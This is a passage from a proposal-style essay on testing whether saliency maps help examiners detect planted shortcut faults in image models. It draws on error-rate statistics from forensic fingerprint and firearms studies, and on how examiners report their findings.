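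Forensic studies show how much a few participants can affect the results. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 fingerprint examiners gave 14,224 responses, and one examiner made most of the false identifications. If someone else had volunteered instead, that error rate might have been less than half as high. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) also found that a limited number of their 173 examiners made most of the errors, so they used a statistical model in which each examiner can have a different error rate. The estimated rate of false matches for bullets was 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31% to 1.42%.

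Cases also differ in difficulty. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the same-finger pairs they were shown. If these errors were spread evenly across pairs, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. The estimate from the data was 0.85%, nearly three times as high, because certain distorted prints misled many examiners.

Saliency maps may similarly help examiners with some models and mislead them about others. Suppose the effect on accuracy averages 10 points but varies between pairs of models with a standard deviation of 20 points. With only 12 pairs, the uncertainty from the choice of pairs alone would be about 11 points either way, however many examiners took part. With 60 pairs, it would be about 5 points. Even then, a study with 62 examiners in each group would have about a 62% chance of detecting the effect, not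 the 80% calculated above, because that calculation allowed for differences between examiners but not between cases. Training more small image models is cheaper than recruiting more examiners, so the researchers should use as many pairs as they can verify.

The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between examiners and between cases, and lets the effect of the maps vary too. Lukassen and colleagues used one that treated their 60 forecasts as a sample and their two AI judges as fixed, so their results may carry over to other forecasts of the same kind but not to other judges.

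### Using the results in an examiner's report

Examiners in established forensic fields often don't know how reliable their methods are. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines. Some said a false positive was impossible, others put the rate as high as 50%, and 79% could not name a source for their estimate. The laboratory should therefore give examiners the measured false positive rates.

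Suppose that examiners with genuine maps gave these verdicts in the study:

| | "Relies on the mark" | Inconclusive | "Does not rely on it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective models | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Sound models | 12% | 48% | 40% |

An examiner in a real case who concludes that a model relies on the hospital tag could then write: "In a controlled study, examiners using this method reached the same verdict for 60% of models that relied on such a mark and 12% of models that did not. The verdict is five times as likely if the model relies on the mark." An inconclusive verdict would be half as likely if the model relies on the mark, so a court should not treat it as neutral.

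The examiner should not write that the model is 83% likely to rely on the tag, because that figure is correct only if the probability was 50% beforehand, as it was in the study. If it was 10%, the same verdict raises it to about 36%. Swofford and colleagues point out that judging the starting probability is usually outside a forensic examiner's role. The report can still give both figures to show how much the final probability depends on the other evidence.

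Each rate also needs a margin of error. If examiners never made a particular mistake in 60 independent verdicts, the true rate could still be about 5%, or higher if a few people gave all the verdicts.

Swofford and colleagues also distinguish how well a method performs from whether the examiner followed it. The study's error rates apply only if the examiner used the same maps, settings and order of steps as the examiners in the study. An examiner who tried three baselines and chose the clearest map has used a different method, with an unknown error rate. If examiners in the study often disagreed about the same model, the average error rate may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the examiner who signed the report. The examiner should disclose how sure they had to be before giving a firm verdict, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine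 the probative value and legal utility* similarly recommends that forensic examiners disclose when they have changed their threshold for a particular case.

A second examiner who doesn't know the first verdict can catch some mistakes. In the 2011 fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false identification. But in the newer study, different examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. Two examiners who see the same misleading saliency map may well make the same mistake, so the second examiner should begin with direct tests of the model.

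### Objections to the design

Planted faults may differ from natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suspect that planted behaviour leaves traces that make it easier to find, and a printed tag is easier to recognise than a subtle difference between scanners. The researchers can reduce the problem by planting weaker faults and by adding models that learned a shortcut by accident. They would verify the accidental shortcuts in the same way, by editing images and counting changed answers, and report them separately.

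The objection also affects some results more than others. Maps that fail to reveal a large printed tag are unlikely to reveal a fault that is harder to see, but success with the tag doesn't establish the success rate in real incidents. The placebo result may carry over better, since a borrowed map is unrelated to the model's fault, whether planted or natural. Ulery and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in their fingerprint research. They considered a representative sample of casework impracticable, so they chose difficult prints and asked participants whether these resembled their normal work. A large majority of those who answered said they did.

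Qualified examiners are also scarce. Finding 169 fingerprint examiners was possible because theirs is an old profession, but there is no comparable pool of people who investigate AI systems. The researchers could start with the three most important groups (no output, placebo and genuine), which requires 186 people. If each examiner instead judges four cases in each condition, about 80 people are enough, because comparing each examiner with themselves removes most of the differences in skill. This assumes that the maps affect everyone about equally. An examiner who notices something odd about a placebo map may distrust the genuine ones afterwards, so the order of conditions has to vary.

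The researchers could start with data scientists, then recruit a smaller number of professional investigators of AI systems. Language models can help test the materials, but they can't replace either group, since the same tool can affect two models quite differently. The researchers should avoid recruiting people who helped develop the explanation method. Suh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood the method.

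Supporters of explanations may object that examiners use maps to get ideas, not to prove anything. Suh and colleagues accept a version of this argument, saying that broad user testing is probably unnecessary when scientists use explanations to discover a principle that experts can then check directly. The study can test this use by adding a seventh group that gets both the genuine maps and the software for direct tests, with the same ten minutes in total. If maps are a good source of ideas, this group should name the right mark more often, or sooner, than the group with direct tests alone, especially when examiners received no note from a colleague.

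Maps can also lead examiners to wrong hypotheses, just as noisy outputs misled the AI agents in AuditBench. The researchers should count how many irrelevant marks each examiner tests before finding the right one, and how often examiners wrongly report a fault in a sound model. If the maps pass this test, examiners have good reason to use them early in an investigation and can cite them in the final report to explain why they tried a direct test.
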